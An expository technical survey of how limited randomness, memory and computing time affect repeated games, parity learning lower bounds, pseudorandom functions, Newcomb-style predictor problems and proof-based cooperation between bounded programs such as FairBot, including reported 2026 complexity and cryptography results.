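The picker with the repeating table flips k coins and then reuses the results forever. The effect of this reuse is clearest when random bits are limited but memory and computing time are not. Suppose the game lasts n rounds and the loser of each round pays the winner 1. Budinich and Fortnow prove in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2018) that if the picker has at most n(1 − g) random bits, a deterministic guesser can win an average of at least g per round.

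The guesser has the picker's program but not its random bits. It runs the halving algorithm on the possible settings of those bits, guessing the move that most of the remaining settings produce. There are at most 2^(n(1−g)) settings, all equally likely.

Suppose a share p of the list agrees on the more common move. The guesser wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain is 2p − 1. If it is right, the list shrinks to a share p of its former length. If it is wrong, the list shrinks to a share 1 − p. The base-2 logarithm of the list's length therefore falls on average by

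H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

We define a running total as the guesser's winnings so far minus log₂ of the length of the list. In each round, this total rises on average by 2p − 1 + H(p), which is always at least 1. The terms 2p − 1 and H(p) are 0 and 1 at p = ½, and 1 and 0 at p = 1. Between these points, H lies above the straight line 2 − 2p that joins its endpoints, so the sum is greater than 1. For example, at p = ¾ it is 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31.

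The total starts at −n(1 − g) or higher and rises by at least n over the game, so on average it ends at ng or more. The list always contains the true setting, so the logarithm of its size cannot be negative. The guesser's expected winnings are therefore at least ng, or g per round.

For example, if the picker has 60 random bits for 100 rounds, the guesser wins at least 70 rounds on average, or at least 40 more than it loses. Against a picker with r random bits, this guesser makes at most r/2 mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. The halving algorithm makes at most r mistakes in the worst case for a list of 2^r candidates. The average is lower here because the picker's bits are random, so the guesser is right at least half the time even while it is still learning.

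The picker can reach this limit by flipping a coin in each of the first 60 rounds and then playing 0 for the remaining 40. The guesser wins about 30 of the first 60 rounds and all of the last 40. Reusing the random bits in a more complicated way can't improve on this against a guesser with unlimited computing time.

Budinich and Fortnow use the result to determine when approximate equilibria exist. A pair of strategies is a g-equilibrium if neither player could gain more than g per round by switching. They prove that a g-equilibrium exists if and only if both players have at least n(1 − g) random bits. With that many bits, both can play randomly for the first n(1 − g) rounds. After that, one always plays heads while the other alternates between heads and tails. Both players break even on average, and either could gain at most g per round by exploiting the other's pattern.

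If later rounds count for less, a limited supply of random bits can be enough for an endless game. Suppose each round is worth 1% less than the one before. After 459 rounds, all the remaining rounds together are worth less than the first one. Players with 459 random bits each can flip coins until then and follow fixed patterns afterwards. Neither could gain more than the value of the first round by exploiting the other's pattern.

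### Stretching a short seed

The guesser in the proof must track up to 2^(n(1−g)) settings, which takes far too long unless there are very few random bits. Limits on computing time therefore help the player who is short of random bits. Budinich and Fortnow show that players whose computing time is at most polynomial in n can stay within a very small margin of equilibrium using n^δ random bits, for any δ > 0 and large enough n, if and only if one-way functions exist. With δ = ½, a million rounds would require about a thousand random bits, though a million may not be large enough for the theorem to apply.

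If one-way functions exist, each player can use a pseudorandom generator to stretch a short seed into n moves. No efficient opponent can then win noticeably more than half the rounds, because it would have to predict some of the generator's bits noticeably better than chance.

If one-way functions do not exist, neither do pseudorandom generators. A theorem of Andrew Yao then implies that an efficient program can predict the next move of any player who stretches a short seed into a longer sequence of moves, with noticeably better than even accuracy. Each player could use such a program against the other. They cannot both already be winning, so at least one would gain by switching to it.

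A player can also use extra computing time to make up for having few random bits. Budinich and Fortnow describe a game in which one player has only C·log n random bits, for some constant C, but more computing time than the opponent. There are only n^C possible seeds, so an opponent with enough time could try them all. If the opponent's time limit is a small enough power of n, neither player can gain much. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that some problems solvable in exponential time require exponentially large circuits.

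### Games that need only a few random bits

Pavel Hubáček, Moni Naor and Jonathan Ullman extended the first of these results to other games in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*. In every two-player zero-sum game where equilibrium requires random choices, such as rock-paper-scissors, the randomness needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They measure randomness by the entropy of a player's choices, so the result also covers biased coins and other sources. They credit Neyman and Okada with showing in 2000 that an opponent with unlimited computing time can gain an amount proportional to the shortfall in randomness. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient opponent can also gain a noticeable amount, but it is not known how much.

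Some games that are not zero-sum need only a fixed amount of randomness, however many rounds there are. For example, in one two-player game, each player can play heads or tails, as in matching pennies, or can cooperate or punish instead. If both cooperate, each gets 3. A player who plays heads or tails against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets −5. A player who punishes gets −11, and the other player gets −10, or −11 if they punish too.

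No pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium of a single round. But in a repeated game, both players can plan to cooperate in every round before the last, then flip a coin to choose heads or tails in the last round. If either player breaks the agreement early, the other punishes them in every remaining round. A player who breaks it gains at most 1 and then loses at least 10, so neither would do so. Each player needs one random bit, even for a million rounds.

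Arthaud (2023), in *Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness*, proves that either a repeated game has an equilibrium in which every player uses a fixed amount of randomness, or in every equilibrium at least one player needs an amount proportional to the number of rounds. No game requires an intermediate amount, such as one that grows like the square root of the number of rounds.

For two players, Arthaud also gives an exact condition for when a fixed amount is enough. Either a single round has an equilibrium without random choices, or the game meets two requirements. First, some mixture of outcomes must give each player at least the lowest payoff the other could force on them without randomizing. Second, some equilibrium of a single round must give at least one player more than the lowest payoff the other could force on them by any means, so that the threat of losing the extra payoff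 can keep that player to the agreement.

Matching pennies fails the first requirement. If the opponent doesn't randomize, a player can always choose the winning reply, so the lowest payoff the opponent can force is 1. But one player's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both average 1.

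## Can a short secret defeat an agent with far more memory or computing time?

A short secret can defeat such an agent, although only the result about memory is proved without assumptions. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proves that a learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many rounds to learn an n-bit secret. For this result, the environment needs fresh random bits in every round. If the agent has limited computing time instead, a key of a few hundred bits is enough and the environment needs no further random bits, provided that one-way functions exist.

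### Parity learning

The environment holds a secret string x of n bits. In each round, it shows the learner a random n-bit string a, and the learner guesses a bit b, which is 1 if the number of positions where a and x both have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. The learner then sees the correct value of b, which gives it one equation modulo 2 in the bits of x.

Suppose the secret is 1011, with bits x₁ to x₄:

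| Round | a | Sum asked for | b | Secrets still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1010 | x₁ + x₃ | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0110 | x₂ + x₃ | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1101 | x₁ + x₂ + x₄ | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0011 | x₃ + x₄ | 0 | 1 |

Adding the first three equations leaves only x₄, because x₁, x₂ and x₃ each appear twice and cancel. The right-hand sides add up to 1, so x₄ = 1. The fourth equation then gives x₃ = 1, the first gives x₁ = 1, and the second gives x₂ = 0.

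Gaussian elimination is the general method for solving equations this way, and it is fast. The learner needs n independent equations. A new random equation is nearly always independent of the earlier ones until the learner has almost n, so it needs only 1.6 extra samples on average, or about 1,002 samples in total for a 1,000-bit secret.

If a is a sum of earlier strings, the learner can work out b in advance. Otherwise b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A learner that remembers everything therefore makes at most n mistakes and about n/2 on average, which matches the half a mistake per random bit that Budinich and Fortnow's result allows. An agent with x built in makes no mistakes, so the environment defeats any agent that continues to be right only half the time.

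### How much memory the learner needs

Raz's theorem covers learners with at most cn² bits of memory and unlimited computing time between samples, where c is any constant below 1/20. For each such c, there is a constant α > 0 such that a learner that sees at most 2^(αn) samples finds the secret with probability at most about 2^(−αn). Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager had conjectured a result of this kind. Before Raz's proof, nobody had shown, for any learning problem, that a learner with only enough memory for one sample needs to see many samples.

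For a 1,000-bit secret, n²/25 is 40,000 bits. A learner with slightly less memory than that fails unless it sees exponentially many samples, while one with about a million bits can store 1,000 equations and solve them. The theorem leaves α unspecified, so it doesn't give the number of samples needed for n = 1,000.

The learner can use far less than a million bits if it simplifies the equations as they arrive. After k equations, it can express k bits of the secret in terms of the other n − k, which takes about k(n − k) bits of storage. This is largest halfway through, at 500 × 500 = 250,000. If the learner instead waits for samples whose last 250 bits are all zero, which turn up once in 2^250 rounds, about 140,000 bits is enough, because these samples involve only 750 bits of the secret. Raz's theorem rules out any learner with clearly less than n²/20 bits, which is 50,000 here. These results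 leave open what a learner can do with between 50,000 and 140,000 bits.

With barely more than 1,000 bits of memory, a learner can still try every possible secret in turn and drop each one at its first wrong answer. Ruling out a wrong secret takes two samples on average, so the search takes about 10^301 samples.

The environment needs little more memory than the secret takes up, since it can read each bit of a in turn and keep a running count modulo 2. At n = 1,000 it can hold off a learner with almost 40 times its memory. The ratio grows with n. With a million-bit secret, which fits in 125 kilobytes, the environment can hold off a learner with nearly 5 gigabytes.

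Williams's method of recomputing instead of storing does not help here, because it relies on rereading the input. Raz points out that a learner can always get a new sample that is just as good, but can't get the old one back.

The same environment works as a cipher. If two people share x, they can use b to mask one bit of a message, and an eavesdropper with less than n²/25 bits of memory learns almost nothing about that bit, even after seeing a great many earlier pairs of a and b. Encrypting a bit takes about n steps, whereas in earlier schemes of this type it took at least as many steps as the eavesdropper had bits of memory.

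### Why a few stored equations do not help

The strings that satisfy a set of linear equations form an affine subspace. For example, 200 independent equations in 1,000 unknown bits have 2^800 solutions, so the subspace has dimension 800. Raz first considers learners in which each memory state represents a subspace known to contain the secret. A new sample lowers the dimension by at most one, and the learner can also forget equations.

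To find a 1,000-bit secret, such a learner must at some point know 200 independent equations. Its chance of reaching any particular memory state that holds 200 such equations depends on how often it gets a useful sample. A sample brings the learner closer to that state only if its string a is a sum of strings from the equations the learner already has and the 200 in that state. Before reaching the state, the learner has at most 200 equations of its own, so at most 2^400 of the 2^1,000 possible strings qualify. Each sample therefore has at most a 2^−600 chance of being useful, and the learner needs 200 useful samples.

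For any choice of 200 rounds, the chance that all of them are useful is therefore at most 2^−120,000. There are fewer than 2^10,000 ways to choose the 200 rounds from 2^50 samples. A 40,000-bit memory has 2^40,000 states, so even the sum of the chances for every state in every round is below 2^−69,000.

The hard part of the proof is handling learners that may store something other than equations, such as running totals. Raz shows that, given any memory state, the secret's distribution is close to a mixture of distributions over affine subspaces. Giving each subspace its own state would create too many states, so Raz sorts the subspaces into groups and replaces each group with one larger subspace that has nearly the same distribution. This still multiplies the number of states by a factor exponential in n², so the proof works only if the learner's memory is a small enough fraction of n².

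### The environment's supply of coin flips

The environment stores only n bits, but it uses n new random bits in every round. With a 1,000-bit secret, a million rounds take a billion random bits. The learner sees all of these bits, so they don't have to be secret, but the environment needs an outside source for them. It is therefore not a closed finite machine, and its small memory understates its resources.

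Suppose the environment used a pseudorandom generator with a 1,000-bit seed instead. A learner with unlimited time could store about 1,050 bits of the first strings and the first 1,050 answers, then try every combination of seed and secret until one reproduced both. This search needs about 5,000 bits of memory plus whatever the generator needs to run, and the total can be far below the 40,000-bit limit.

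In 1990 Noam Nisan constructed a generator that fools every observer with S bits of memory, however long the observer computes. But its seed is longer than S bits, so an environment that used it would have to hold more bits than the learner. Fortnow reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fully derandomized logarithmic-space computation, which means that algorithms with very little memory can solve the same yes-or-no problems without coin flips as with them. But these algorithms can reread their input, and the result doesn't give the environment a supply of unpredictable strings, so the problem remains.

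### Other rules, noise and repeated samples

*Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (Garg, Raz and Tal, 2017) proves a similar bound beyond parity, for any rule whose answers split almost evenly between the two values over every large set of questions and every large set of possible secrets. At its strongest, the bound means that the learner needs either memory proportional to the length of the secret times the length of a question, or exponentially many samples. Almost every randomly chosen rule qualifies. The bound also applies to learners that only try to predict answers slightly better than chance, without recovering the secret.

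Longer questions can increase the memory needed to learn a secret of the same length. For example, the environment could ask for sums that include products of two secret bits, such as x₁x₂ + x₅ + x₃x₉. With a 1,000-bit secret there are 500,501 possible terms, and the learner needs on the order of 250 million bits of memory, ignoring constant factors. The environment still stores only 1,000 secret bits, but each question now uses about half a million coin flips.

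The environment can also give some wrong answers. Garg, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise*, prove that if each answer is right with probability ½ + ε, a parity learner needs memory of order n²/ε or exponentially many samples. Their method for finding the secret stores about n/ε² samples, which takes n²/ε² bits, and they conjecture that much less memory would not be enough. If the answers are right 55% of the time and n = 1,000, the lower bound is 20 million bits and the method uses 400 million, again ignoring constants. Noise also makes the problem slow, because that method checks every possible secret against the stored samples.

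A learner that sees the same samples again, in the same order, can use its first pass to decide what to watch for in the second. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does not help much if the number of passes is fixed, because the learner still needs either memory proportional to n² or exponentially many samples. However, the paper's general theorem divides n² by a number proportional to 100^(3^q) for q passes. With three passes that is about 10^54, so the theorem gives no useful bound for any secret that a computer could store. The paper also gives an algorithm that makes q passes and needs only about n²/log q bits, so enough extra passes do save memory.

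Li, Wang and Zhang published further multi-pass bounds in 2025. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) extends exponential tradeoffs between memory and queries to finding a point that satisfies hidden constraints, where the learner chooses its own queries.

In some environments, a shortage of memory slows a learner much less than it does in parity learning. Garg, Sundaresan and Velusamy (2026), in *XOR-Functions and Beyond in the Random Query Model*, consider an environment with a fixed n-bit string. In each round it picks a random position and shows the bit there. A learner with S bits of memory needs about n²/S rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, to decide whether the two halves of the string are identical. For a million-bit string and 1,000 bits of memory, that is about a billion rounds. Halving the memory only doubles the number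 of rounds, because every position keeps coming up again, whereas a 1,000-bit question in parity learning almost never repeats.

### A short key against a fast learner

Parity learning is easy for an agent with enough memory, because Gaussian elimination is fast. The environment can defeat an agent with plenty of memory but limited time by using a pseudorandom function, which is a rule, fixed by a short random key, that gives an answer to every possible question. No polynomial-time agent without the key can tell the answers from coin flips, even if the agent chooses the questions.

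Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1984 how to build a pseudorandom function from a pseudorandom generator. Suppose the generator stretches 128 bits to 256. The environment starts with its 128-bit key and reads the question one bit at a time. For each bit, it runs the generator on the current string and keeps the left half of the output if the bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. The answer is the first bit of the final string. For the question 1011, the environment keeps the right half, then the left, then the right twice.

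The proof that this works replaces the generator's outputs with coin flips one level at a time. At the start, the answers come from the key, and at the end they are random. An observer that can tell the start from the end must also detect one of the replacements. It could then tell the generator's output from coin flips, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. One-way functions are enough to build pseudorandom generators, so they are also enough to build pseudorandom functions.

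The environment can ask the questions in numerical order, so it needs only a 128-bit key, a 128-bit counter and some working space. Once it has the key, it uses no more coin flips, and it is a closed finite machine. It would run out of 128-bit questions only after 2^128 rounds. An agent could record every answer and still be unable to predict the next one.

If one-way functions exist, then for a random n-bit key, an agent whose running time is polynomial in n is right with probability at most negligibly above one half. The agent must be fixed before the key is drawn, since an agent that happens to contain the key is always right. The theorem describes what happens as the key gets longer, so it does not guarantee that any particular 128-bit cipher is secure.

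An agent that can try all the keys wins. It stores about 150 answers and looks for a key that reproduces them, and the chance that at least one wrong key also fits is about one in four million. This takes only a few hundred bits of memory plus space to run the function. But there are 2^128 keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines, each testing a trillion keys per second, would need about 11 billion years to try them all. Adding one bit to the key doubles the agent's work and uses one more bit of the environment's memory.

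Environments that don't look like ciphers can also be hard in this way. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1994 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time learner can learn every finite automaton from random examples. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) gives an example with very simple rules. A junta is a function of N bits whose value depends on only a few of them. If N is a million and 20 of the bits matter, there are about 4 × 10^101 possible sets of 20. Vardi shows that no polynomial-time learner can learn all juntas that depend on log₂ N bits, and that trying every set is not far from the best possible method.

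Vardi's proof assumes that a problem called learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is noisy parity learning with a larger modulus. The learner gets sums of secret numbers modulo q, with a small random error added to each sum, and has to distinguish these sums from random numbers.

### What the results of 2026 change

3-SAT can no longer serve as an example of an exponentially hard puzzle, because the exponential time hypothesis has been refuted. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in a polynomial times 2^O(n log log n / √log n) time, so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input.

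A faster 3-SAT algorithm has little effect on an environment with a short key. One can turn the search for a key into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula needs a variable for nearly every logic gate in the circuit that computes the answers, so a circuit with 20,000 gates needs about 20,000 variables or more. Even cutting the exponent from 20,000 to 2,000 would leave far more work than trying all 2^128 keys. The algorithm could beat exhaustive search only if the circuit were barely larger than the key.

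OpenAI's two algorithms save no time on formulas of any realistic size. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better one is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99.

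P versus NP is still open. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time agent can find a key that fits the answers it has seen, so short keys give no protection against it. A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that short keys protect against such an agent, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy for most random keys. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which concerns computing polynomials with additions and multiplications, and it doesn't show that one-way functions exist. Raz's theorem does not depend on any of these questions.

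A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and LWE (learning with errors) is closely related to finding short distances in one. Some cryptographic systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. The November results on lattices include a quantum algorithm, found by Anthropic, that solves certain structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n) for lattices of a fixed rank. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the number of steps from 2^100 to 2^121, whereas an exponential number of steps, 2^n, would be squared. For large n, a secret hidden in such a problem therefore has much less protection against an agent with a large quantum computer than it would if the problem took exponential time.

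According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the current US standards, many more than older attacks need. The panel expects the attack to improve, though it is unclear whether the improvements will threaten the standards. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Vardi's version of LWE has no such structure, so its assumption still stands. The panel also mentions separate attacks that use the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis to break structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

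An agent can sometimes beat a short key without trying all the keys, by finding a shortcut that nobody knew about. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics. They are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the US post-quantum standards.

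An environment could in principle avoid relying on a single candidate one-way function. Leonid Levin described a specific function, built by combining all short programs, that is one-way if any one-way function exists. This function is far too inefficient to use, but its existence means that breaking one cipher after another would not by itself give polynomial-time agents a way to beat every short key.

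## Can a predictor with less computing power than the agent still win?

A predictor can get an agent's choice right without running the agent, because a short proof can show what a long computation will output. In some games, the agent's extra computing power then hurts it, and it earns less than a one-line program would. The relevant measures are computing time and the length of the proofs each side can search.

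### Newcomb's problem

The best-known game of this kind is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the closed box alone or take both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

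| Agent's choice | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever the closed box holds. Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes, so it recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the box. But suppose the predictor is right with probability p. Agents that take one box then average 1,000,000p dollars, and agents that take both average 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. Agents that take one box do better whenever p is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin flip.

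Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. There is less to dispute if the agent is a program and the predictor reads its code, because a programmer who wants the money should submit a program that takes one box.

### When the agent can run the predictor

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is much more powerful than the agent. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, reversed this in a version called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor can't simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's code and computing power. The agent can run the predictor's entire program, so it learns what is in the closed box before it chooses.

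Suppose the agent simulates the predictor and treats the result as a fixed fact. If the closed box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 instead of nothing. So the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this short argument without knowing how the agent's simulation will turn out, and it leaves the closed box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

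A program that takes one box without computing anything would have received $1,000,000. The predictor resembles Alexander and colleagues' extended environments, whose rewards depend on what the agent would do, but it predicts without running a copy of the agent.

### A game of demands

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe another game, credited to Vladimir Slepnev, in which the stronger player does worse. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that can simulate the human completely and choose the best reply.

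The agent's best reply is 5 if the human writes 5, 3 if the human writes 7, and 1 if the human writes 9. If the human writes 10, the agent gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to let the human have the money. The highest safe demand is therefore 9, which gives the human $9 and the agent $1. The human needs to know only that the agent will predict the number and choose its best reply, and can work this out without simulating anything. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent in this way.

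The agent could protect itself with a policy that makes large demands unprofitable. For example, it could accept a demand x above 5 with a probability slightly below 5/x, and otherwise write 10 so that nobody gets paid. A human who writes 9 would then average just under $5, so writing 5 would be better. This policy works only if the human knows it beforehand. Against someone who writes 9 regardless, the agent would average about $0.56 instead of the $1 it would get by always accepting.

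### A model with two limits on proof length

Slepnev turned Drescher's story into a formal model in 2011. The agent uses a kind of algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein call proof-based updateless decision theory. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, searching for a proof that one of its actions leads to that payoff, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also describe how programs run.

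In a simple form of the model, the agent considers proofs of up to M characters. The predictor considers proofs of up to N characters and fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. We assume that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

First let M be so much larger than N that one of the agent's proofs can contain a complete record of the predictor's search. If the predictor found a proof that the agent takes one box, the agent could prove that the box is full and that taking both pays $1,001,000. That payoff is first on its list, so it would take both, and the predictor would have proved something false. The predictor therefore finds no proof and leaves the box empty. The agent can prove that the box is empty, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. It can't find a proof of a higher payoff, because it would act on that proof and not receive the money,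 which would make the proof's conclusion false.

Now suppose N is far larger than M and has a short description. The agent can't trace the predictor's search, but it can use a more general argument. If it takes one box, a record of its run proves that it did, and the predictor can search far enough to find that proof. Taking one box therefore pays $1,000,000, and the agent does so if M is large enough for it to complete this argument. The same algorithm thus earns $999,000 less when its own limit is very large.

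Both searches are far beyond real computers. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, there are about 4 × 10^180 strings of 100 characters.

A second version of the model limits the predictor's computing time. The predictor runs the agent for N steps and, if it hasn't finished, assumes it will take both boxes. A program that takes one box immediately gets the million, but an agent that searches for a proof before choosing may run out of time. Suppose N is a random 100-bit number. Any proof about this game has to include N, so it is more than 100 bits long. Trying every string of 100 bits takes about 2^100 attempts, which is more than N, so the agent is still searching when the predictor stops.

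The agent can succeed if N is enormous but easy to describe, such as 10^(10^(10^10)), because it then has time to find a short proof that covers both its choice and its own running time. The outcome depends on how N compares with the time needed to find a proof that mentions N, so the description length of the predictor's time limit matters as well as its size.

### What short proofs can and cannot settle

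A proof can be much shorter than the computation it describes. Suppose a program checks every whole number n up to 10^100, and takes one box unless it finds an n for which n(n + 1) is odd. No computer could finish this run. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so n(n + 1) is always even and the program takes one box. The predictor can prove this in a line or two because the argument covers every n at once, so it doesn't need to run the individual checks.

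Not every agent allows such a shortcut. An agent that can run the predictor can use the diagonal construction to do the opposite of what is predicted, but in Slepnev's model this is a poor defence. Suppose the agent takes both boxes if it computes that the closed box is full, and only the closed box if it computes that the box is empty. The predictor can't prove that this agent takes one box, because it would then fill the closed box and the agent would take both. So the predictor leaves the closed box empty, and the agent takes only that box. The prediction is wrong, but the agent gets nothing, while an agent that always takes both boxes gets $1,000.

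Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give an example in which proof length is the only obstacle. A program searches for a proof of up to k characters that it will play action D. If it finds one, it plays C, and otherwise it plays D. A proof that short would make its own conclusion false, so none exists and the program plays D. A record of the whole failed search would prove this, but it is longer than k characters. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* uses a similar agent, whose action has only long proofs because a short one would change what it did.

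Many programs take a default action when a search fails. Predicting that action requires a proof that the search fails, and nobody knows in general how long such a proof must be. Duclaux and colleagues trace several unresolved cases to an open problem about the length of consistency proofs. For every n, one can prove that no derivation of at most n characters reaches a contradiction from the axioms. Such a proof needs at least n^ε characters, for some ε above 0, but nobody knows whether about n characters are enough.

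### Limited programs that prove things about each other

So far only one side has waited for a proof about the other's choice. If both sides wait, it seems neither will ever act. The usual setting for this problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting.

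Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so it never cooperates with a defector. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other once k is large enough. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, all of them either expected both to defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

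The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system such as Peano arithmetic proves the statement "if p is provable, then p is true", it also proves p. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. When p is a contradiction, Löb's theorem implies that any such system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

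*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses Löb's theorem to show that FairBot cooperates with itself if it can search proofs of any length. Critch's version of the theorem covers searches with a limit on proof length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let the limit f(k) grow faster than the logarithm of k. If the system proves, for every k, that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then the system also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The result assumes that a formal check of a proof is at most a constant times as long as the proof, which Critch considers reasonable for practical systems.

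Critch's proof uses a sentence ψ(k) that refers to itself. It means "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) is true", where g grows more slowly than f but still faster than the logarithm. For large k, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. A somewhat longer proof then establishes that ψ(k) has such a proof.
2. Putting this together with ψ(k) itself gives a proof of p(k) that is shorter than f(k) characters.
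3. By assumption, a proof that short guarantees that p(k) is true.
4. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, p(k) is true. But that is exactly what ψ(k) means, so these steps have proved ψ(k).
5. The argument is the same for every large k. Applying it to one particular k adds little more than the digits of k, so the result fits within g(k) characters. By step 4, p(k) is true.

For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two copies with limit k cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so the assumption holds with f(k) = k. The final step is short because even 10^100 takes only 333 binary digits to write.

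Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different limits. Two such programs cooperate if both limits exceed a certain threshold, even if one limit is a trillion times the other. This requires each program to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and to have an extra search allowance that grows slightly faster than the length of the opponent's code. The weaker program therefore needs enough capacity to reason about its opponent's code, but it doesn't need enough to rerun its opponent's search.

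The outcome also depends on what a program does when its search fails. Duclaux and colleagues study CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. They prove that FairBot, which they call DupocBot, exploits CupodBot at every shared limit k. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Lean, a proof assistant, has checked the argument. The result answers a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell left open in 2022, at least for the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use.

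Bárász and colleagues compare the Prisoner's Dilemma with shared code to Newcomb's problem. The predictor in Slepnev's model acts like FairBot, since it fills the closed box only if it can prove that the agent takes one box. An agent could follow a similar rule, taking one box if it finds a proof that the closed box is full and both otherwise. With suitable limits, Critch's theorem then implies that the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. Slepnev's agent misses this outcome because it first looks for a way to get $1,001,000.

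### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to give the agent stronger axioms than the predictor. The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. Suppose the agent searches a limited number of proofs in ZFC, and the predictor can search all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent can then prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it does. It takes one box and gets the million.

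But here the predictor has more computing power. If the two swap roles, the agent can search all proofs in Peano arithmetic, work out the result of the predictor's limited search in ZFC, and then take both boxes. Because ZFC lets the predictor trust the agent's proofs, it can prove that the agent will do this, and it leaves the box empty. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, repeats the analysis with halting oracles, imaginary devices that determine whether a program ever stops. So stronger axioms help an agent trust a more powerful predictor, but they don't solve Drescher's problem.

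An agent can also choose a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, before it learns which situation it is in. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with blackmail. A researcher can release a virus that will cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper. But the researcher releases it only if the agent can be expected to pay, so an agent with a policy of refusing never faces the threat.

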